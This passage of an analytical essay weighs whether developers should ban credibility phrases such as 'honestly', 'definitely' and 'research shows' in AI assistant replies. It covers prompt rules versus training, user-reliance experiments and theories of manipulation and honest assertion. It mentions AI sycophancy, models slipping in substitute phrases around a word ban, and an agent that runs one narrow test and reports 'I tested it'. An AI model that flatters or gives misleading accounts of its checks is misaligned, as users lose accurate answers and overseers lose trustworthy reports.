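confident answer: 2p − L(1 − p)

hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

no answer: 0

A hedged answer is better than no answer when p is above 50%, and a confident answer is better than a hedged one when p is above 1 − 1/L. If L is 2, so that the outcomes are evenly spaced, the second threshold is also 50%, and hedging is never the best choice. If L is 5, the model should answer confidently above 80%, hedge between 50% and 80%, and decline to answer below 50%. How often an assistant should hedge therefore depends on how much worse a confident mistake is than a hedged one, which the ranking does not specify.

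The document also has a rule of thumb that the model should express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does. This is a better guide than a word list for deciding whether "I'm not sure" belongs in an answer. But it requires the model to judge both its own accuracy and the user's situation, and a developer can't check compliance by searching for words.

### A rule in a prompt and a change in training

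OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on 27 April to reduce GPT-4o's flattery quickly, and began replacing the model the next day.

A language model's output depends on its weights (numbers set during training) and on the text it receives. A system-prompt rule changes only that input text.

| | Rule in the system prompt | Change in training |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer changes | The instructions before each conversation | The model's weights |
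| When it takes effect | As soon as the developer adds it | After a training run and new tests |
| Where it applies | Products whose prompt includes it | Every product that uses the model |
| What outsiders can see | The wording, if the developer publishes it | Only the change in behaviour |

The third row shows that the "honestly" rule has limited reach. Anthropic publishes these prompts for its website and mobile apps, and notes that the updates don't apply to its API, the service through which other companies build products on Claude. A shop's customer-service assistant built on Opus 5 would have no rule against "honestly" unless the shop's developers wrote one. An improvement in the model itself, however, reaches every product that uses the model. For example, Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6.

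Training is also harder to limit to the intended change. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer also made more errors. A ban on three words is much narrower than a request for warmth, and there is no evidence that it would make answers less accurate.

The published text doesn't include everything a model has been told. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a feature missing from the published prompt, it described further instructions that Anthropic adds when certain tools are on, including guidelines on web search and citations. If the model's account is accurate, Anthropic may have rules about authority phrases that outsiders can't read. The Opus 4.7 prompt has no rule against "honestly", but Anthropic may still have minded the word and trained the habit out, as Willison supposed.

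### Whether banning a word removes the habit

A limited search found no published count of how often Claude or any other assistant writes "honestly", and no test of whether the ban works. The complaints show that users notice the word, but not how common it is.

The test would be easy to run because the API comes without the published prompt. A researcher could send the same 1,000 questions to one model with and without the rule, then count the banned words in its replies. The count should also include words and phrases that serve the same purpose, such as "frankly", "candidly" and "I'll be honest". The result might look like this, with invented figures:

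| Uses per 1,000 replies | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 40 | 2 |
| Other sincerity markers | 3 | 25 |
| All sincerity markers | 43 | 27 |

Someone who searched only for "honestly" would report a fall of 95%. The fall in all sincerity markers would be 37%.

Two observations are weak evidence that this kind of substitution happens. Anthropic banned "honestly" in the Opus 5 prompt and added "honest caveat" to the ban three months later, so the model may have switched to a similar phrase, though it may equally have used both from the start. Earlier prompts also discouraged bullet points, and Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 write "bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", with short points packed into dense paragraphs. This is one reader's impression, but it describes models that followed the rule against bullet points and still wrote lists.

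Giving the reason for a rule may help a model apply it to words that aren't listed. A model told that the listed words sound disingenuous should also avoid "frankly", which the list omits. Anthropic seems to have moved toward giving reasons. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as saying that the newest models do better with shorter prompts and that examples tend to constrain them. The company now tries to steer them more through context than through flat prohibitions. The "honestly" rule also gained its explanation between February and July 2026, though it kept the list of words.

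## The argument for restricting the phrases, premise by premise

Anthropic's stated reason for banning "honestly" is that the word sounds disingenuous. That could justify the ban even if the word never led a user to accept a wrong answer. A developer who wants such a rule to protect users from mistakes needs a longer argument:

1. The phrase says little about whether the answer is right.
2. It makes users accept more answers.
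3. The extra acceptances include enough wrong answers to do net harm.
4. Deleting the phrase helps, although users may believe the remaining plain statement just as readily.
5. A style rule costs less than other remedies.

If all five premises are true of a phrase, developers have good reason to restrict it. But a premise can be true of some kinds of phrase but not others.

| Premise | Sincerity markers | Confidence markers | Warm wording | Authority phrases |
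|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Says little about accuracy | Probably true, but nobody has measured it | Mostly true | True of stock greetings and praise | True if there is no source to inspect |
| 2. Raises acceptance | Unknown | No evidence of a rise over plain wording | Probably true, but one greeting does little | Untested without a link |
| 3. Does net harm | Unknown | Unsupported, because premise 2 is | Only if errors are common or costly | Plausible if the evidence is invented |
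| 4. Deletion helps | Unknown, and could backfire | Very little | Slightly, but users also accept fewer right answers | Removes a false claim but not a wrong answer |
| 5. Costs less than other remedies | True | True, but hedging would do more | True, unless users value the warmth | True, but a source would do more |

### What the phrases reveal about accuracy

A phrase is informative if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. In the 2023 tests by Zhou and colleagues, about 20% of answers contained a confidence marker, and 53% of those were right. Markers appeared in 17% of wrong answers, which implies a rate of about 24% among right answers. Answers with a marker were therefore more likely to be right than answers overall (53% compared with about 45%), but much less likely than "I'm certain" suggests.

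Users can't learn anything about accuracy from a greeting that opens every reply, but they might from "honestly". If an assistant wrote the word mainly when correcting popular misconceptions, it could mark answers that the model had good grounds for. A test on questions with known answers would show whether replies containing the word are more often correct.

An authority phrase doesn't show whether the research it refers to exists. Biswas and Lin warn that a transparency score that gives credit for such wording would reward systems for sounding well sourced.

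### What the experiments could detect

Premise 2 is about what users do, and small changes in behaviour are hard to detect. For each wording, researchers need about this many judgments:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

In this formula, p is the share of plainly worded answers that users accept, and d is the change that researchers want to detect. The difference between two observed shares has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). At the usual 5% significance level, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Setting d to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

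If users accept 60% of answers in plain wording, detecting a 2-point change takes about 9,600 independent judgments for each wording, while detecting a 10-point change takes about 384.

The same formula gives the smallest change that each existing experiment could reliably detect. The table treats all judgments as independent.

| Experiment | Wording tested | Judgments per wording | Smallest detectable change | Change found |
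|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Relying on the Unreliable* | Confidence markers | About 880, if evenly split | 4 points | Almost none |
| REL-A.I. | One greeting | 1,500 per agent | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| *The Decision to Verify* | Praise, emojis and emotional words | About 300 on wrong answers | 11 points | Up to 15 points |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Praise and emojis | About 72 | 23 points | At most 6 points |

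The 1.7-point rise for greetings looks too small for the experiment to have detected. Each person in REL-A.I. saw both agents, which makes a comparison more sensitive than the formula assumes, but the significance test is a bigger concern. For another result in the same paper, Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of their data for each agent and ran a t-test on the resamples, which gave a t-value of about −62 from only 50 participants. Drawing more resamples would move that value even further from zero without adding any evidence. Correcting for the number of resamples brings it to about −2, which is borderline. If they tested the greetings the same way, the rise could easily be chance.

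For "honestly" and "research shows", premise 2 remains a guess based on studies of credibility and trust.

Real judgments are also rarely independent. In Biswas and Lin's chat logs, about 21% of the variation in whether users questioned an answer came from differences between conversations. If one participant's judgments were as alike as those within a conversation, and each person judged five wrong answers, a study would need about 17,500 judgments per wording instead of 9,600, from 3,500 people.

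A study with two wordings and 3,500 people for each would be large for academic researchers but not for an AI company. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, paid participants a base rate of $1.28 for a session of about ten minutes. Paying 7,000 people at that rate would cost about $9,000 before fees and bonuses.

### Small effects across a billion answers

An effect too small for these experiments to detect could still matter. Suppose that assistants give a billion answers a day, 5% of them wrong, and that a phrase raises acceptance of wrong answers by 1.7 percentage points. The phrase would then add 850,000 accepted errors a day:

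1,000,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.017 = 850,000

The 1.7-point rise is an assumption based on the uncertain result for greetings. If the phrase raises acceptance of right answers by the same amount, users also accept 16.15 million more right answers each day. Whether the phrase does more good than harm depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one.

Suppose a user who rejects an answer spends a minute looking it up. The 17 million extra acceptances then save 17 million minutes a day, so the phrase does net harm only if an accepted error does harm equivalent to more than 20 minutes of lost time on average. A wrong answer about plant diversity probably does no harm, but a wrong command that deletes files could set the user back by days.

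When a phrase raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it does net harm if

share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer > share right × cost of rejecting a right one

| How much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one | The phrase does net harm if accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 4 times as bad | 80% |
| 19 times as bad | 95% |
| 99 times as bad | 99% |

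The experiments on warm wording found similar rises for right and wrong answers, so the table roughly applies to warm wording too. Premise 3 is probably false for everyday questions to an accurate assistant. It is more plausible for medical doses, legal deadlines and subjects on which the assistant is often wrong. We can't tell from a total of 850,000 errors whether a rule should cover every conversation or only those on these higher-risk subjects.

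### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting "definitely" leaves a plain statement, and people in the capital-city game relied on plain statements about as much as on confident ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest that models hedge without being asked and use plain statements only when confident. On this evidence, premise 4 fails for confidence markers unless hedges replace them.

Deleting the phrases might still help indirectly. Players who had seen confident wrong answers also relied more on hedged answers, so removing "I'm certain" from wrong answers could help users keep treating hedges as warnings. But if plain statements sound just as confident, wrong answers stated plainly may have the same effect.

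*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) could almost settle this. The study randomly assigned the AI a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not its reasoning contained an error. But the neutral tone includes mild hedges such as "likely" and "suggests", so testing a ban on "definitely" would require a fourth version with no marker at all.

Sincerity markers may either raise or lower users' reliance, so deleting them could make over-reliance worse. Deleting a greeting should remove whatever small effect it had on reliance, for right answers as well as wrong ones.

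### Trials of other remedies

Premise 5 is true if "cost" means money, since adding a line to a system prompt costs a developer almost nothing. But the rule is worthwhile only if it works, and other remedies have at least been tested in trials.

Bo and colleagues compared three of them with ordinary advice from GPT-4o. They asked 400 people two logic questions from the US law-school admission test and had them estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. The researchers made the advice right on only about half of the logic questions. They counted only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

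| Remedy | What the participant saw | Logic questions | Jar estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | A closing reminder to verify the information | Less over-reliance and less under-reliance | No improvement in appropriate reliance |
| Highlighting | Red or pink marking on words to which the model gave a low probability | Less over-reliance, with no clear gain overall | Fewer people fully adopted helpful advice |
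| Implicit answer | The reasoning without the final answer | Less over-reliance, with no clear gain overall | Less over-reliance, but more under-reliance on one measure |

The main measure of success was the rate at which people followed good advice divided by the rate at which they followed bad advice (H/F in the earlier notation). This ratio can rise when people become more cautious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With d′ fixed at 0.78, for example, accepting 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones gives a ratio of 1.4, while a stricter threshold that accepts 50% and 22% gives 2.3. The disclaimer's result on the logic questions is more convincing than a higher ratio alone, because people became less likely to accept wrong answers and also less likely to reject right ones.

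*PaperTrail* summarises this trial as showing that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective. That is fair for the logic questions but not for the jars. No remedy significantly improved the accuracy of final answers on either task. Across all groups, participants got 36.0% of the logic questions right on their own and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

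The remedies also had drawbacks. Leaving out the final answer made people take significantly longer, and in some conditions participants gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the AI than after right ones. Bo and colleagues, whose participants saw the disclaimer only four times, warn that people may learn to ignore one that appears on every reply.

A longer warning may not help people decide when to rely on an AI. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026; not the team that ran the trivia games) compared a standard disclaimer with more detailed risk information about AI health advice in a 500-person experiment. The detailed versions reduced trust, especially when they described risks specific to health, but didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on the AI. People who knew more about AI felt more confident after reading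 about the risks, while those less inclined to analytical thinking felt less confident. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether anyone's decisions improved.

A disclaimer could itself act as a credibility-signaling phrase. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may read "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign of honesty and so miss the warning. If so, an assistant that used a disclaimer instead of "honestly" might sound just as candid.

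None of these trials included a group that saw replies with only the confident, warm or sincere wording removed. The disclaimer is nearly as easy to implement as a ban, and some evidence supports it, at least for one task.

### Influence without reasons

Some arguments for restriction don't depend on over-reliance. One is that words like "definitely" are manipulative, even when the answer is right, because they raise belief without giving a reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence.

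But not all influence that works without giving reasons is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of dressing up for an interview. One smart outfit is poor evidence of what someone is like every day, but it seems odd to call wearing it manipulative. "Great question!" may be similar. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, and their accounts cover different phrases.

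| Account | What makes influence manipulative | Phrases it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | The target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware | Warm wording, if it works unnoticed |
| Trickery | It presents bad reasons as good ones, or otherwise induces a faulty state of mind | "Research shows" when there is no research, or "I'm certain" about a guess |
| Pressure | It makes refusal costly | None of the usual phrases |
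| Carelessness | The influencer ignores whether the method reveals real reasons | Any phrase that a developer encourages only because it works |

Some of these accounts are hard to apply to AI systems, which may not have intentions. Claudia Mills's version of the trickery account, which the encyclopedia quotes, requires the manipulator to know that the reasons they offer are bad, and it isn't clear that a language model knows this in the relevant sense. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, by the philosopher Michael Klenk, grants that the trickery account explains many standard cases but argues that it "fails where it matters most".

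Klenk's own view is the carelessness account, which suits AI better because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. Suppose a developer rewards replies that users rate highly, and the model learns to write "I'm certain" more often. If the developer never checks whether those answers are more accurate, the influence is careless, even if nobody wanted to deceive anyone. By contrast, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines harmful manipulation as deliberate, which would exclude this case.

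A developer who chooses a tone because it makes people believe more than the evidence supports is responsible for that choice, and can't defend it by saying that every answer must have some tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the case of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train on the way to a job interview. Some bumping is inevitable there, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door on purpose.

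The argument depends partly on whether the phrases cause over-reliance. Robert Noggle holds that manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes, so on his view a developer would still need evidence that the phrases cause mistakes. Massimo Renzo's account also covers people who do what they have reason to do but for the wrong reason, such as a user who accepts "Colombia" only because the assistant sounded certain.

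Shlomo Cohen, by contrast, uses "manipulation" so broadly that it includes much of the tact that eases awkward conversations. He denies that manipulation is even typically bad, so for him, calling a greeting manipulative wouldn't show that anything is wrong with it. The manipulation argument is therefore a strong reason to restrict invented research and unfounded certainty, but a weak reason to restrict "I'm happy to help!"

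### What honest assertion requires

Another argument comes from the ethics of assertion. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) defines an act as honest to the extent that it gives the other person objective reasons to trust the speaker to cooperate. The test is whether a fully informed adviser would recommend trust, and the word "honestly" gives such an adviser no reason to do so.

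They also argue that a speaker can be dishonest while saying only true things. In their example, St Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors, who didn't recognise him, asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed past. An agent that runs one narrow test and reports "I tested it" misleads in the same way.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add a maxim to Grice's, which they call Consideration. It forbids a speaker from asserting something if the speaker has reason to think that a listener who knew the speaker's evidence wouldn't rely on it, given what is at stake. In their example, Norma has read a forecast and believes that it won't rain. She can say so to someone who is deciding whether to take an umbrella, but she should hedge if she says it to Bob, who is planning a hike that rain would make dangerous.

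This supports asking speakers to hedge out of consideration when the stakes are high, rather than banning words. Plain statements are still allowed when the stakes are low. Norma would be wrong to tell Bob "It won't rain later", even though that sentence contains no confidence marker. By the same reasoning, an assistant that is unsure whether two drugs are safe together shouldn't say "They're safe", with or without "definitely".

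Redundancy is a simpler reason to delete the phrases. Grice's maxims include "be brief", and "honestly" usually adds a word without adding content. That justifies editing the phrases out, but it is a weak moral complaint, since few people would call a wordy reply dishonest. The argument also fails when a phrase has a purpose, such as preparing the user for bad news.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues acknowledge limits to their account. They think honesty applies only to systems that are appropriate to treat as persons, which may exclude today's assistants. They also note that AI's social role is unclear, which makes it hard to tell which norms apply. The same assistant may serve as a search tool, a tutor and a companion, and these roles have different purposes.

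### Objections to restriction

A ban on "I'll be honest" could make criticism harsher. "This essay is weak" is blunter than "I'll be honest, this essay is weak", and some users will be more upset by it. But an assistant can soften criticism by telling the user what to keep as well as what to fix, as in "The evidence is good, but the second section doesn't support your conclusion." This may also avoid a risk with softening phrases, which seemed to make people take a flaw less seriously in Hamilton and colleagues' watch experiment.

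A better objection is that warm words can comfort people in distress. Someone who has just lost a parent may want sympathy rather than information, and warm words serve that purpose. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues make a similar point about therapists, who can withhold their personal beliefs without being dishonest because sharing them wouldn't help the patient. People also seem to value AI for comfort. Participants in Zhou, Tu and colleagues' experiment still preferred it for emotional companionship after reading about its risks.

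An exemption for comfort shouldn't extend to factual claims in the same reply. If a grieving user asks whether it is safe to take a sleeping pill after drinking, sympathy is appropriate, but the answer should be as accurate as it would be for anyone else. Models trained for warmth made more errors, and the increase was larger when users expressed sadness.

Users may also prefer replies with these phrases, and overriding that preference needs a justification. They may not prefer confidence markers, though. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) says that training on human feedback pushes models towards confident replies, probably because they seem more helpful. But the raters whose choices Zhou and colleagues examined slightly preferred plain text to text with confidence markers, and liked hedged text least. Banning "definitely" would therefore fit those raters' preferences, but requiring hedges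 would go against them.

The evidence on flattery is mixed. Participants in *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) trusted a model less, in both their ratings and their behaviour, when it agreed with their beliefs instead of answering truthfully. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite when an AI took people's side in personal conflicts. This may be because people welcome support in a quarrel but resent it on a factual question. Both studies concern the content of replies, so neither shows that users would miss phrases such as "Great question!" if they were removed.

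Finally, a ban could hide a model's overconfidence. If a model writes "I'm certain" in wrong answers, a ban would remove that evidence without making the model less likely to guess. This would be a real problem for outside researchers, who often have only the text of the replies. But most overconfidence already doesn't show in the wording. Even in the 2023 tests, which mostly asked models to express certainty, 83% of wrong answers had no confidence marker. Developers can still compare a model's internal probabilities with its accuracy, or test it without the style rule.

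### Choosing between rules

A developer who accepts only part of the argument has options besides a ban.

| Rule | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban listed words | Sincerity markers used as filler | The model may switch to other phrases, and wrong answers remain |
| Allow the words only when they inform | Sincerity markers before unwelcome news | A word search can't check compliance |
| Tie confidence to accuracy | Confidence markers and hedges | The model needs a good estimate of its own accuracy |
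| Require evidence | Authority phrases and claims of checking | Few users open links, and a bad link may reassure them |
| Leave tone to the user | Greetings, praise and emojis | Asking for warmth can change what the model claims |

Tying expressed confidence to accuracy addresses over-reliance most directly, because it gives users a reason to doubt the answers most likely to be wrong. Real models are far from the perfect hedging in the capital-city game, and a line in a prompt is unlikely to produce it. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, models used more hedges than confidence markers before training on human feedback, and fewer afterwards. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more hedged examples to the training data and teaching raters about their bias against uncertainty, but warn that just swapping the labels on existing ratings could introduce new biases.

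The best rule for "research shows" and "I double-checked this" is to require evidence. The assistant would have to cite a source instead of saying "research shows", and could say "I double-checked this" only when a log records what it checked. Good links reduced over-reliance in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, so this rule has direct support that a ban lacks. The developer would also have to test whether the linked page supports the answer, because otherwise the model could meet the requirement by linking to any page on the subject.

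Letting users choose a warm tone avoids much of the argument that warm wording is manipulative. Someone who has switched on a friendly style knows why the assistant is being friendly, so the influence is less hidden. The setting should control only greetings, praise and emojis, because models in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests became less accurate when the system prompt asked for empathy and validation. Before offering the setting, a developer could check that the assistant's answers to the same questions stay the same with it on and off.
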